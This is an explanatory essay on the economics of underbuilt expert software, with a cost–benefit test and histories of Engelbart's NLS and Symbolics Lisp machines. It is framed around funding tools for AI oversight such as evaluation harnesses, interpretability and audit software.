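# Why powerful expert tools get underbuilt, and what that implies for AI oversight tools

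## What expert tools and oversight tools are, and when a tool is underbuilt

An expert tool takes real effort to learn and lets a trained user do much more than an untrained one. The spreadsheet is an example. A first-time user can type in numbers and add up a column, while an accountant with a few months' practice can build a model of a whole company, change one interest rate and see every figure that depends on it update.

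Spreadsheets found a vast market, but some other computer systems for skilled users did not, or lost the market they had. Examples include NLS, which Douglas Engelbart's laboratory built in the 1960s for writing and working together on screen; early hypertext; Lisp machines, workstations designed around the Lisp programming language; and many tools for formal verification, which uses machine-checked proofs to show that a program or chip meets a specification. Admirers of these systems often say that the world lost something valuable because nobody could make it profitable. The claim is relevant today because the people who check AI systems also need demanding, specialised software, and part of that software does not exist yet.

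### Overseers and their tools

An overseer is anyone whose job is to check an AI system, such as a member of a developer's safety staff, an outside evaluator, an auditor or a regulator. An oversight tool is software that an overseer uses to inspect, test, monitor or audit an AI system. The main kinds are interpretability tools, evaluation harnesses, monitoring software and audit software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes AI auditing as a developing but still immature field. It adds that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which gives human staff one more system to check.

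Interpretability tools show or change what happens inside a model. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and these tools help researchers find out what some of the numbers stand for, or alter them to see whether the model behaves differently. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the AI company Anthropic wants such tools now because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it out, so people who read the models' answers and written reasoning may catch fewer problems.

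An evaluation harness runs a set of tests on a model, scores the results and records what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches a test in which a model has to repair a login page that lets people in with an empty password. The harness gives the model its instructions and tools and records every step. It then checks that an empty password no longer works, and it can have a second model grade the quality of the new code. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the harness repeats the task several times and combines the scores. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made *Inspect*, a harness that anyone can download and extend.

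Monitoring software watches a model and alerts someone, or steps in, when it misbehaves. Audit software lets outsiders examine a model that its developer wants to keep secret. In the ideal arrangement that Casper and Mindermann describe, the evaluator never gets direct access to the model's parameters (the stored numbers that define it), and the developer never learns exactly which tests the evaluator ran. They consider secure auditing infrastructure known to be possible. Much of the engineering remains to be done, and people still need to settle how much access each kind of evaluation needs. This unfinished work could mean that audit software is underbuilt, or only that it is new.

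### Fixed costs, public goods and external benefits

The fixed cost of a tool is the cost of building and maintaining it, which does not depend on how many people use it. Almost all of the cost of software is fixed, since one more copy costs almost nothing. Fixed costs put small groups of buyers at a disadvantage. Marginal Revolution's *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007), a review of a book by the economist Joel Waldfogel, gives the example of theatre. Nobody sets up a stage and hires a cast to perform Samuel Beckett for five people, so on a given night there may be a Beckett play in New York but not in Topeka, Kansas.

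Waldfogel's argument, as Knowledge at Wharton reports it, requires that fixed costs be high and that groups of buyers want different things. His evidence came from American cities. A larger share of Black residents listened to the radio where the Black population was larger, and the number of white residents made no difference. A typical city has one major newspaper, and Black residents were less likely to subscribe in cities with more white residents, because the paper followed the majority's taste. Trained users are similarly a minority among software buyers, and a company that can afford to make only one product has a reason to aim it at beginners. Waldfogel accepts that a bigger market or cheaper customisation eases the problem. The reviewer at Marginal Revolution is less pessimistic than he is, and would have given more weight in the book to satellite radio, which reaches thinly populated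 places. Software can also be sold across borders, so a group of experts too small to support a product in one country may support it worldwide.

A published interface idea is a public good, because others can use it without paying and without using it up. In *Novel user interface ideas are public goods*, the software designer Andy Matuschak recounts that Apple spent years on its multi-touch screens and Google copied them in under a year. Everyone with a phone gained from the copying, but a company that expects to be copied has less reason to pay for the next idea. Copying doesn't always ruin the inventor, though. Matuschak gives the example of Adobe, which kept its position by locking customers in while rivals freely copied its interface ideas.

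Tools for research and testing fall between public and private goods. O'Sullivan (2021), in *Innovating the Research & Innovation 'Toolkit'*, argues that such tools raise an industry's productivity only when many firms adopt them, which makes it hard for any single firm to keep enough of the benefit to recover the cost. The benefits are also hard to estimate in advance because they arise at so many stages of development. O'Sullivan quotes a US government strategy that found the quantum technology field still too small to sustain an industry of toolmakers. The argument rests on economic reasoning and examples, and the size of the shortfall is unknown because national statistics do not count spending on these tools as a category.

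An external benefit of a tool is a benefit to people other than its buyer or user. If an auditor uses software to find a dangerous fault in a model before its release, the people who escape harm benefit from the software without having paid for it.

Open-source software, which anyone may copy free of charge, can be worth far more than it costs to write. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School, quoted by Willison (2025), value widely used open-source software at $4.15 billion on one measure and $8.8 trillion on another. According to The Decoder, the smaller figure is the cost of rewriting all the packages once, and the larger is the cost if every company that uses them had to write its own. The larger figure surely exceeds what companies would pay, since many would share the work, buy something else or go without. The software exists even though its makers give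 it away, because volunteers, governments and companies with reasons of their own sometimes cover a fixed cost that sales would never cover. For example, the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect to everyone in May 2024 and runs many of its own evaluations on it, according to the institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*.

### A test for underbuilding

A tool is underbuilt when it is worth more to everyone it affects than it costs to build, yet nobody builds or maintains it because nobody can recover the cost. Dixit and Stiglitz (1977), in *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity*, state that a product is worth making if its revenue plus the consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, can cover its costs. This principle is a starting point for assessing a particular tool, but their paper leaves out external effects. For expert tools, the calculation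 must include those effects and the effort of learning to use the tool.

The symbols are:

- *n*, the number of users
- *v*, what each user gains per year over the next best tool
- *T*, the number of years of use
- *L*, the learning cost: the time and lost output a user spends before the tool pays off
- *p*, the price, which each user pays once
- *F*, the fixed cost of building and maintaining the tool
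- *E*, the total external benefit

A user adopts the tool if *vT* > *L* + *p*. A company builds it if *np* > *F*. The tool is worth building if *n*(*vT* − *L*) + *E* > *F*. The price does not appear in this last condition because it only moves money from user to company. If the tool is worth building but *np* is less than *F*, it is underbuilt unless someone funds it through something other than sales.

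Suppose a tool has 500 possible users and would cost $12 million to build and maintain. Over the tool's life, each user would gain $30,000 in exchange for an $8,000 price and $10,000 worth of effort to learn it, so all 500 would adopt it. Other people would gain another $20 million. Revenue would be 500 × $8,000, or $4 million, so no company would spend $12 million to build and maintain the tool. Its total value, after subtracting the effort of learning, would be 500 × $20,000 plus $20 million, or $30 million. The tool is underbuilt, and the world loses $18 million in net value if nobody builds it.

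Of that $30 million, the seller collects only $4 million, users keep $6 million, and outsiders get the other $20 million. Raising the price to $20,000, the most any user will pay, would bring in $10 million, which is still less than the $12 million cost. At the original price, the seller would need 1,500 users to cover the cost. But whether the tool is underbuilt depends most on the external benefit, *E*. Without it, the tool is worth $10 million and costs $12 million, so the company is right not to build it. The tool is worth building if *E* is more than $2 million, so anyone who calls a tool like this underbuilt has to give some reason to believe that *E* is that large.

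A tool can also be underbuilt even if it has no external benefit. Suppose *F* is $8 million, *E* is zero, and the tool is worth $10 million to its users. A company would build it if it could charge more than $16,000, but not if the threat of copying holds the price at $8,000.

The test simplifies a good deal. Real users differ, so any single price turns some away and undercharges others. Dixit and Stiglitz point out that a market could reach the best outcome if sellers could charge each buyer what the product is worth to them, but sellers seldom can. The test also treats a dollar gained in year five like a dollar spent today, although buyers must learn the tool before they gain from it. Anthropic makes this point about evaluations, whose "costs are visible upfront while benefits accumulate later". A buyer who discounts the later gains too heavily, or cannot see them, will turn down a tool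 that would have been worth buying.

Fixed costs can also lead to overbuilding. Mankiw and Whinston show in *Free entry and social inefficiency* that when a new firm takes some of its sales from existing firms, entering the market is worth more to that firm than to society, so too many firms may enter. *E* therefore has to include rival sellers' losses, which can make it negative.

A tool is underbuilt when outside money spent on it would do more good than it costs. This can happen even if no company has made a mistake. In the main case that Dixit and Stiglitz work out, a free market offers exactly as many products as a planner would choose if every firm had to cover its own costs. Only a planner who can subsidise firms does better, and that planner has more products made.

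### What a tool's disappearance proves

The fact that a tool fell out of use does not by itself show that it was underbuilt. It may have been superseded, meaning that people abandoned it because a cheaper alternative became good enough, or its owners may have run it badly.

A rival tool is a good enough replacement only if it is good enough for everyone affected, including outsiders. Suppose that in the first example a cheap rival improves until the expert tool's advantage over it, *vT*, shrinks from $30,000 to $15,000. Each user has to put in $18,000, so users leave. If the rival protects outsiders equally well, *E* falls to zero and the total value falls to $2.5 million, far below the cost, so nobody is worse off when the expert tool disappears. If the rival does nothing for outsiders, *E* stays at $20 million and the expert tool is underbuilt, even if its former users are content.

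Bad management can cause a tool to fail even if a competent company would have sold it at a profit. Bad design can also cause a tool to fail, and more funding does not necessarily fix it. Matuschak argues in *Tool-makers usually lack connection to a serious context of use* that start-ups listen too much to early adopters who like playing with new technology, and that academics generally test their tools in artificial settings on artificial data. A tool made that way may offer its users very little, in which case *v* is low no matter who pays for the tool.

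If a tool failed because it was superseded, there should have been a rival that did the same job for less money at the time, not twenty years later. If it failed because of bad management, another company with a similar product should have survived. Underbuilding is more likely if trained users still wanted the tool, nothing cheaper replaced it, and selling it to nearly all of them would not have covered its cost.

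Economists have the same difficulty with Waldfogel's minorities. *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* warns that a small group can have fewer products aimed at it without the market being biased against it. A radio station for a small audience may cost as much to run as one for a large audience, so it can be right for the small audience to have fewer stations. To measure any bias, the paper estimates what two groups of listeners want, infers the stations' fixed costs, and compares the actual mix of stations with the best mix it calculates. Figures like these are hard to find for a computer system that went out of use decades ago.

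The expert tools with written histories are not a representative sample. People write about a system like NLS because it failed commercially and later designers came to admire it. Tools that failed and deserved to are mostly forgotten, and successful ones, like the spreadsheet, no longer strike anyone as expert tools. Someone reading about the admired failures will keep finding that the tools were hard to learn and may conclude that this is why they failed, but accountants had to put effort into learning the spreadsheet too. Much of the testimony also comes from people who built or loved the system. These cases can show in detail how a cause works, but to find out how often it decides the outcome, we have to look at the expert tools that sold.

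## The cost of learning Engelbart's NLS

Douglas Engelbart was an electrical engineer who wanted computers to help people work through complicated problems, alone and in groups. His laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, built NLS ("oN-Line System") with money from NASA, the Air Force and ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In December 1968 he demonstrated it for 90 minutes at a conference in San Francisco, working from the stage on a computer 30 miles away. He also gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, which his group had invented a few years earlier. Almost every desktop computer later came with a mouse, but NLS never had more than a small following.

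One explanation is that NLS took too much effort to learn. Maynard, an NLS programmer in the 1970s, calls the learning curve "a major barrier to commercial adoption" in *IDE Nostalgia*. On this account, *L* in the test for underbuilding was too high, and people turned down a valuable tool because they would not put in the time to learn it. NLS is a good case for checking this because its makers and users wrote down how long they thought it took to learn, and some of its engineers later redesigned much of it for people with no technical training.

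### How a skilled user worked

NLS stored every document as an outline. Each paragraph, heading or line of program code was a "statement" with its own address, such as 3b4, and a user could move or copy a statement together with everything beneath it. The user could also change how a file looked without changing the file. *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*, a 1986 talk by Engelbart, describes displaying only the first line of each statement, the top levels of the outline, or the statements containing a certain word. Links led from one document to an exact passage in another, so NLS was an early form of hypertext. People in different places could also share a screen. During the 1968 demonstration, Engelbart and his colleague Bill Paxton, who was in Menlo Park, could each control the same display.

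A trained user kept the right hand on a three-button mouse and the left hand on a keyset, a device with five piano-like keys. The user typed each letter with a chord, which meant pressing one or more keys at once. Starting from the thumb, the keys had the binary values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the values in a chord added up to the letter's place in the alphabet. The thumb alone typed *a*, the index finger alone typed *b*, and the two together typed *c*. The 24th letter, *x*, took the ring finger (8) and the little finger (16). Five keys allowed 31 chords, enough for the alphabet and five other characters. Holding down mouse buttons while striking a chord changed it to a capital, a number or symbol, or a command to change the view.

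Editing commands were usually two letters, one for a verb and one for a noun. Maynard describes adding a new command to NLS's own code. He held down mouse buttons and chorded *x*, which reduced the display to one line for each procedure. He chorded *c* and *b* for "Copy Branch", clicked on the procedure most like the one he wanted, clicked where the copy should go, and clicked again to confirm. Then he chorded *r* and *w* for "Replace Word", clicked on the old name and typed the new one. He remembers the whole sequence taking less than two seconds. That seems too fast for so many clicks and a typed name, but it is easy to see why he enjoyed it, since his eyes never left the code and he never had to move the mouse to a menu.

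NLS still had a keyboard for long passages, because it was faster than the keyset for continuous typing. Engelbart (1973) valued the keyset because people could use it with one hand and without looking at it. He also estimated that pointing at something on the screen took about as long as three to six keyset strokes. A one-letter command was therefore quicker than clicking on a button, if the user had learned the letter.

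### When learning pays for itself

Users spend time learning a tool at the start and recover it a few minutes a day, only on days they use it. Suppose that learning takes 40 hours and then saves 10 minutes a day. Forty hours is 2,400 minutes, so the user breaks even after 240 working days, or about a year. Someone who uses the tool for two years ends up 40 hours ahead, while someone who stops after six months is still 20 hours behind.

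An employer with equal numbers of two-year and six-month users would still save a net average of 10 hours a person. But the employer may not know who will stay, and a worker who expects to move on has little reason to volunteer. The result also depends heavily on the daily saving. At five minutes a day, even the two-year user only recovers the time spent learning NLS.

Engelbart made the same kind of calculation with a larger daily saving. He expected people to use NLS for hours every day, repeating the same basic commands. He argued that designers put too much weight on making systems for such work easy to learn, and that nobody expects to drive a car without training. He pictured specialised command languages that would take professionals years to master. In his later talk he compared easy software to a tricycle, which needs no practice but doesn't take its rider very far.

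Many people refuse to learn even when learning would benefit them. John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson, researchers at IBM, called this the "paradox of the active user" in a 1987 essay. They had observed people learning and using word processors and other office software. Newcomers tended to skip the manual and try to produce a real document straight away, even when some reading would have saved them trouble. They assumed that the software worked like things they already knew, such as typewriters, and got stuck where it didn't. Experienced users settled on a few methods that worked and seldom looked for faster ones because they were too busy with their work.

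These habits were not entirely fixed. Rosson surveyed 121 secretaries, researchers and programmers at a research laboratory for *Effects of Experience on Learning, Using, and Evaluating a Text Editor*, and found that experience with the editor predicted several aspects of how people used it, including customisation. Still, the paradox makes a demanding tool even harder to sell, because the seller has to find customers who will gain from it over the years and are also willing to stop work now to learn it.

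### How hard it was to learn

The people who built and used NLS thought the keyset was easy. Maynard became proficient in about two days and found it much easier than learning to touch-type. If two days means 16 hours, saving 10 minutes a day would recover that time in 96 working days, and even the six-month user would save four hours more than they spent learning. Engelbart recalled that his six-year-old children learned the code in less than a week. SRI once tried to use the keyset to test whether computer-aided training helped people learn a physical skill, but the experiment failed because everyone learned too quickly for the training to make a difference. In a separate test, six people also improved within hours.

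All of this evidence comes from Engelbart's institute or people who worked there, and Maynard notes that knowing binary arithmetic helps. People elsewhere were less keen on the keyset. Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970, hired many of Engelbart's engineers, and built the Alto, a personal computer that came with a mouse and a keyset. McJones (2014), who designed operating system software at Xerox from 1976 to 1981, knew of only one or two people there who used the keyset. He writes that the mouse was quick to learn, but the keyset took more time than most people would give it. According to Maynard, people at PARC used the keyset most for a game, *Maze War*.

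One of Engelbart's former engineers had written an Alto editor, called UGH, that imitated NLS. McJones remembers that his colleagues enjoyed watching one of them demonstrate it and then went back to Bravo, PARC's own editor. They were mostly skilled programmers and already had keysets on their desks, so neither a lack of technical ability nor price explains their choice.

The effort of learning the keyset is one possible reason, but the benefit may also have been small. Most Alto programs used only the mouse, so someone who learned the keyset could use it in very few of them. Ken Shirriff, an engineer who connected one of Engelbart's keysets to a modern computer, quotes David Liddle of Xerox in *A USB interface to the "Mother of All Demos" keyset* (2025). Liddle said that the keyset tended to slow people down unless they were exceptional system programmers, and that it suited clerical staff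 even less. If he was right, most users would have gained nothing from it, but it is unclear how much practice the people he had in mind had. Shirriff found four-finger chords physically difficult in a short trial and was unwilling to spend much time learning them.

The keyset was also only one part of NLS, and it was an optional extra when the system went on sale commercially in the late 1970s. A fairer test of the whole system would compare it with its rivals. In 1979 Teresa Roberts, a doctoral student at Stanford, compared NLS with two other text editors, TECO and Wylbur, and with a Wang word processor. Whiteside, Archer and colleagues report that in her tests TECO and Wylbur were significantly slower to use than NLS and the Wang, and that TECO stood out as harder to learn.

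Roberts's test covered only the basics. Robertson, McCracken and Newell (1981) used her materials on another editor, and their paper, *Experimental Evaluation of the ZOG Frame Editor*, describes the speed test as 53 marked corrections to short documents. *The evaluation of text editors*, a later paper by Roberts and Thomas Moran, extended the method to nine editors and again measured how quickly beginners learned basic editing. Such corrections don't require the links, shared screens or elaborate views that made NLS unusual. A beginner could probably learn to edit text in NLS about as easily as in other systems of the time. It is unknown how long it took to master everything else, or how much a person gained by doing so.

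### A different user at Xerox

PARC rejected NLS because its researchers were designing for different users, not because it was slow. *Machinery for managers* (Schirvar, 2023), a history of PARC's research on computer users, explains that Engelbart's group had built for people like themselves, whom he called knowledge workers, and who were willing to spend time on complicated controls. Xerox, by contrast, wanted to sell office machines in large numbers. Bill English, who had built the first mouse for Engelbart before moving to PARC, recalled that his new group began thinking about "the naïve user" and took the secretaries around them as a model.

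In 1973 the computer scientist Larry Tesler ran two studies of how secretaries edit text, which he describes in *1973 User Study Notes*. He watched his main participant, the PARC secretary Sylvia Adams, work with a prototype and asked what she thought of it. According to Schirvar, PARC wanted an editor that people with varied backgrounds could learn quickly.

A PARC psychology group, led by Stuart Card and Thomas Moran with Allen Newell as consultant, started from the same kind of work but used a stopwatch. The group wanted to predict how long a task would take, so that designers would not need to test every prototype on people. In one version of its model, the time for an edit is

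*T* = *T*(acquire) + *T*(keystrokes) + *T*(mental preparation).

The first term is the time it takes to look at the manuscript and see what needs changing, and the second depends on typing speed. The third adds 1.35 seconds whenever the user has to stop and think about the next action. The group's first big experiment, in 1976, had a single subject, a secretary who typed 103 words a minute. A reviewer objected that few people could match her, and the group added computer scientists as subjects before publishing.

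A model like this can show that one text editor is faster than another for a given set of corrections, but not whether a writer with a better view of the document would have asked for different ones. Engelbart expected most of the benefit of NLS to come from that kind of improvement.

By the early 1980s, PARC's intended user had changed again, from secretaries to managers and professionals, because Xerox realised that its computers cost more than an executive could justify spending on a secretary. Schirvar points out that an employer could order a secretary to learn a complicated machine, while a manager was free to refuse. Secretaries were also highly skilled with office machinery, so it was odd to have treated them as naive. Engelbart had always aimed at managers and professionals, so he was asking for the most training from people who were free to refuse it.

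To make their system easier to learn, PARC's designers kept the mouse and the ordinary keyboard but largely dropped memorised commands. The screen imitated a sheet of paper, which office workers already understood. Typing a letter put it on the page, so users did not have to remember which mode the editor was in. This lowered *L*, but the paper-like page lacked much of what NLS could do with an outline.

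### What buyers counted

By 1978 Engelbart was working for Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers and had bought NLS the year before. In a paper for engineering managers, Engelbart (1978), in *Toward Integrated, Evolutionary Office Automation Systems*, distinguished two reasons for putting computers in an office. One was "cost displacement", which meant spending less on support staff or getting more work done without adding any. The other was "value added", which meant better work from managers and professionals. He gave these figures for American white-collar salaries in 1974:

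| Group | Salaries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Managers and administrators | $99 billion | 28.0% |
| Professional and technical staff | $150 billion | 42.4% |
| Other clerical staff | $83 billion | 23.4% |
| Secretaries and typists | $22 billion | 6.2% |

Typing took up only about 30 percent of secretaries' and typists' time, so it accounted for about 2 percent of all office salaries, or $6.6 billion. Managers and professionals earned $249 billion, so a tool that made their work just 3 percent more valuable would be worth more than one that eliminated typing. Yet Engelbart noted that until shortly before he wrote, people had treated office automation and word processing as the same thing.

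Their caution is easy to understand. A firm that buys word processors can count the typists it no longer needs to hire, but the benefit of a manager's slightly better decisions doesn't show up in the accounts. Engelbart was also selling the product, and his table shows how much managers and professionals were paid, not how much his system improved their work. His best support was IBM's judgment, in a study for the Air Force, that NLS "can contribute positively to improved productivity" in programming. That is encouraging but gives a buyer no figure to compare with the price.

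Shirriff reports that access to NLS over ARPANET, the computer network that preceded the internet, cost $48,000 a year in the 1970s. Tymshare later renamed the system Augment and charged the equivalent of about $80 an hour in today's money, much more than an ordinary word-processing service. Suppose a professional whose time is worth $100 an hour used Augment for four hours a day. To cover the daily fee of $320, it would have to save her more than three hours a day or improve her work by an equivalent amount. Over 240 working days, she would pay about $77,000 in fees. Forty hours of learning would have a one-time cost of $7,200, made up of $4,000 in her time and $3,200 in fees, which is less than a tenth of the first year's bill.

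A 1978 trade report, which Shirriff summarises, found that customers were delighted with Augment but complained mainly about its price and difficulty. The difficulty probably made the price harder to justify, because a buyer had to pay for months before finding out what a skilled user could do.

### How the laboratory fell apart

In *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, Bardini and Friedewald (2002) trace the trouble to long before NLS was for sale. In 1967 Engelbart volunteered to run the information centre for ARPANET without first consulting his staff, who were unhappy about it. He hoped that people across the network would come to the centre for documents and stay to use NLS, but most just wanted a library. When the centre went online in late 1971, English and several other senior engineers had already left for PARC or were about to.

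Richard Watson, one of the laboratory's managers, wrote in January 1972 that people elsewhere on the network regarded the information centre as "somewhat of a joke". In October 1973 he explained that this was partly because the centre had to meet its users' needs with NLS, so its staff tended to see those needs in NLS terms and sometimes missed what people wanted. The centre's work also often took second place to the laboratory's larger aims.

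NLS had an advanced mail system that could send whole documents and kept every message in a permanent, searchable archive called the Journal. Outside the laboratory, simpler programs that did much less superseded NLS mail for most of the network's users. The Journal also took effort to learn, because people had to change how they behaved as well as which keys they pressed. Engelbart made recording compulsory, but one colleague could never bring himself to enter a memo that would last forever. After a year or so, almost everyone in the laboratory used the Journal routinely.

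Relations inside the laboratory were bad as well. In 1972 Engelbart divided the staff into four groups and made them meet for at least two hours a week to discuss the organisation and themselves. Staff complained that he worked out ideas alone and then surprised them. Some later took Erhard Seminars Training, an intense self-improvement course, with Engelbart paying half the fee. Bardini and Friedewald's account of this period relies heavily on a fictionalised memoir by Jacques Vallée, which they interpret using a theory about scapegoats, so it is less certain than the part they take from the laboratory's own memos.

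Engelbart's research funding ended at about this time. Bardini and Friedewald write that ARPA stopped its funding in 1974. Engelbart counted twelve continuous years of funding from 1963, which implies about 1975, and in his 1986 talk he remembered significant support until 1977. He added that from 1974 more of the money went to applications that other organisations had chosen, and that work on his own programme virtually stopped, which helps reconcile the dates.

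Bardini and Friedewald explain well why the laboratory lost its engineers, its reputation and its sponsor. The keyset and the effort of learning commands play little part in those events. But if NLS had been easy to learn, more people on the network might have tried it, and ARPA would have had a user community to protect. Bardini and Friedewald also don't explain why two later commercial owners could not build a large business on the system.

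### How much learning cost explains

In 1974, as its research funding ran out, the laboratory began renting NLS to outside organisations, most of them government bodies. It sent out trainers and advisers, so customers did not have to learn the system on their own. SRI sold the business to Tymshare in 1977, and Shirriff writes that Engelbart went with it but had little say in the system's development. McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft manufacturer, acquired Tymshare in 1984. Three years later it released MiniBASE, a program for the IBM PC that offered almost everything Engelbart had shown in 1968 and supported a keyset.

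MiniBASE did not need an expensive connection to a large computer, so it is close to a test of how NLS would have done if it had been cheap. It made little impact. By then its rivals included MacWrite and Microsoft Word, which were easier to learn and good enough for most writing. This fits the explanation that the difficulty of learning NLS held it back. But MiniBASE came out nearly twenty years after the demonstration, and one person using it on a PC would miss whatever a whole organisation might gain from working in the system together.

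The keyset's failure is the best evidence that the time it takes to learn a tool affects whether people adopt it. The mouse and the keyset came from the same laboratory, went to PARC with the same engineers and sat on the same desks, but only the mouse, which took minutes to learn, survived. The comparison is imperfect because the mouse did something the keyboard did badly, while the keyset mostly did what the keyboard could already do. People may have been unwilling to practice the keyset for a few days only because they gained little from it.

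The difficulty of learning NLS was one of several causes of its failure to spread, and probably not the largest. The laboratory was in trouble before it had many outside customers, and the first paying customers faced fees far larger than the cost of their training. Some of the difficulty was also avoidable. By 1968 Engelbart's programmers had begun to separate the user interface from the rest of the software, so someone could have given NLS simpler controls without rebuilding everything else. His own institute did so in the mid-1990s with a government grant. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *About NLS / Augment* describes an interface with windows and drop-down menus, including an option that let people with no knowledge of Augment explore its archives. Institute staff kept using the system until 2011.

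NLS is hard to call underbuilt in the 1960s, because public agencies paid its fixed cost for more than a decade and got a working system. Cheaper programs replaced it as a text editor. There is a stronger case that the rest of the system, the shared archive and the tools for thinking in groups, deserved funding after 1974 that no customer would provide. Supporting that case would have required measuring how much NLS improved the work of trained groups. More funding for the software would have helped only if somebody also paid for people to learn it.

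## Lisp machines and the economics of a small market

Most Lisp machine buyers were programmers who already knew Lisp, and many of them loved the machines, so learning was less of an obstacle than it had been for NLS. But only a few thousand people in the world wanted one, so each buyer had to pay a large share of the fixed cost.

Lisp dates from the 1950s and became the favourite language of AI researchers. Their programs needed a lot of memory and ran badly on the shared computers of the 1970s. In *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, Symbolics co-founder Dan Weinreb recalls fifteen researchers at MIT's AI laboratory sharing one machine with 2 megabytes of memory. Two of the laboratory's engineers, Richard Greenblatt and Tom Knight, had a prototype of a single-user Lisp computer by 1974. In *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a thesis on the AI companies of the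 1980s, Phillips (1999) describes how people from the laboratory started two rival firms, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), in 1980. Texas Instruments and Xerox later entered the market. By 1986 it was worth $200 million a year, and Symbolics had 58 percent of it.

### What the hardware did for a programmer

In many languages, a programmer declares in advance what type of value a variable will hold, such as a whole number. A Lisp variable can hold anything, so every time a program adds two values, the computer must check that they are numbers and of what kind. An ordinary processor needs extra instructions for this. Programmers who wanted speed often switched the checks off, and a program that tried to add a number to a piece of text might then continue with a meaningless result.

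Moon (1987), in *Symbolics Architecture*, explains how the Symbolics 3600 series got both speed and safety. Every value in memory carried a few extra bits, called a tag, that recorded its type. To add two values, the processor treated them as whole numbers while other circuits checked their tags. If both were whole numbers, the processor kept the sum; otherwise it discarded the sum and either converted the values or reported an error. The check took no extra time, but the tags required about 10 percent more memory and 11 percent more disk space.

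Tags also helped with memory management. Lisp programs constantly create temporary data, and the system has to find the data a program can no longer reach so that it can reuse the space. With tags, it could tell at once whether a word in memory was the address of other data or just a number. The 3600 concentrated on the newest data, most of which programs soon discard, and worked in small steps so that the user seldom had to wait. In C, by contrast, programmers release memory themselves, and a mistake can crash the program or corrupt its data.

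A programmer could also change a program while it was running. When one function called another, the call went through a memory cell that pointed to the current version. Redefining the function changed the cell, and every caller then used the new version. When a program hit an error, the programmer could inspect the variables, fix the faulty function and let the program continue. Symbolics also wrote the operating system in Lisp and for many years let customers read and change its source code, so they could inspect and modify the system itself while it ran.

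### Dividing the cost by a small number

Suppose a new processor costs $20 million to design. A company that sells 1,000 machines has to recover $20,000 on each one, while a company that sells 100,000 has to recover only $200. Both have to pay again for the next generation of chips, and if the smaller company skips a generation, its machines stay at the same speed while its rival's get faster.

Moon acknowledged this problem while Symbolics was still the market leader. He expected ordinary hardware to always be "a couple of years ahead" because of its larger market. If processors double in speed every two years, a special design that is two years behind must be twice as fast on equal technology to match ordinary hardware.

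Moon's own figures show how small Symbolics' lead had become. On one Lisp test, a Symbolics 3640 was 2.1 times as fast as a Motorola 68020, the chip in Sun's workstations at the time, after he scaled the 68020's result down from 16 MHz to 10 MHz to match the two processors' basic cycles. At 16 MHz, the Symbolics lead shrinks to about 1.3 times. On the same rough scaling, a 68020 would have caught up at 21 MHz, and Motorola was soon selling 68020s faster than that. However, the 68020 ran the test with its error checks off, while the 3640 kept them on, and Moon warns readers not to take the numbers very seriously.

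Better software could also make up for ordinary hardware. Moon ran the test with two Lisp systems on a VAX, a general-purpose minicomputer, and one was about 2.2 times as fast as the other. The 3640 was only 1.75 times as fast as the faster VAX system.

The processor usually accounted for less than a quarter of the cost of a system, since disks, power supplies and metal cases cost the same whatever language the machine ran. So the chip alone can't explain why Lisp machines were so expensive. Symbolics also had to spread the cost of its software over a small number of buyers. It wrote its own operating system, file system, networking and email, and designed its own monitors. *Symbolics, Inc*, a 1998 paper by Graylin, Kjolaas and two other MIT students, reports that the company spent twice the industry average on research and development in 1987. The paper also quotes Moon's recollection of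 an age of "80% gross margins" in the computer industry. At that margin, a $100,000 machine costs $20,000 to make, and the other $80,000 has to cover research, selling, administration and any profit.

Sun could leave some of its software to outside firms because it used Unix, an operating system that ran on many companies' computers. A firm could write a program once and sell it to the owners of several makes. When Sun launched a new line in July 1987, it told reporters that more than 90 outside developers had moved their software to the new machines or intended to, according to Dow Jones News Service's *Sun Microsystems Introduces Sun-4 Series Of Workstations* (1987). Companies tend to count intentions generously in launch announcements, but Symbolics in its whole history attracted only one company that wrote an application exclusively for its machines.

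### Symbolics in decline

Graylin and colleagues give the company's revenue for the years in which its sales collapsed:

| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

Product revenue fell by 45 percent in two years, while service revenue doubled. Existing customers were evidently still using their machines and paying for training and advice, but fewer people were buying new ones. Phillips writes that by 1987 everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one.

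In 1988 a 3600-series machine cost between $36,000 and $125,000. If Symbolics had earned all its product revenue that year from machines in this range, it would have sold between 450 and 1,540 of them. The cheapest Sun that could run Lisp well enough for development cost $14,000, according to Graylin and colleagues. *Workstation pricing, Sun vs. ISA* (Kegler, 1989) lists a complete Sun386i with 8 megabytes of memory, a 327-megabyte disk and a 19-inch screen for $15,490. Knight, a co-founder of Symbolics, thought its machine was much better than a Sun but told Phillips that it cost twice as much. He was probably comparing the Sun with the cheaper Symbolics models.

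Russell Noftsker, the longtime chief executive of Symbolics, claimed that developers were ten times as productive on its machines as on the alternatives. If that gain had been typical, the price would hardly have mattered. If a programmer cost an employer $60,000 a year, and a Symbolics cost $50,000 more than a Sun and lasted five years, the extra $10,000 a year would pay for itself if the programmer got 17 percent more done. Either the usual gain over a Sun running Lisp was far smaller than Noftsker thought, or buyers had no way of seeing it.

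Even satisfied customers were shopping around. The AI branch of NASA's Ames Research Center owned seven Symbolics machines when it asked for advice on other options in February 1987. *Best LISPM/WorkStation?* (1987), its message to several online bulletin boards, lists Sun, Apollo and VAX workstations alongside other companies' Lisp machines.

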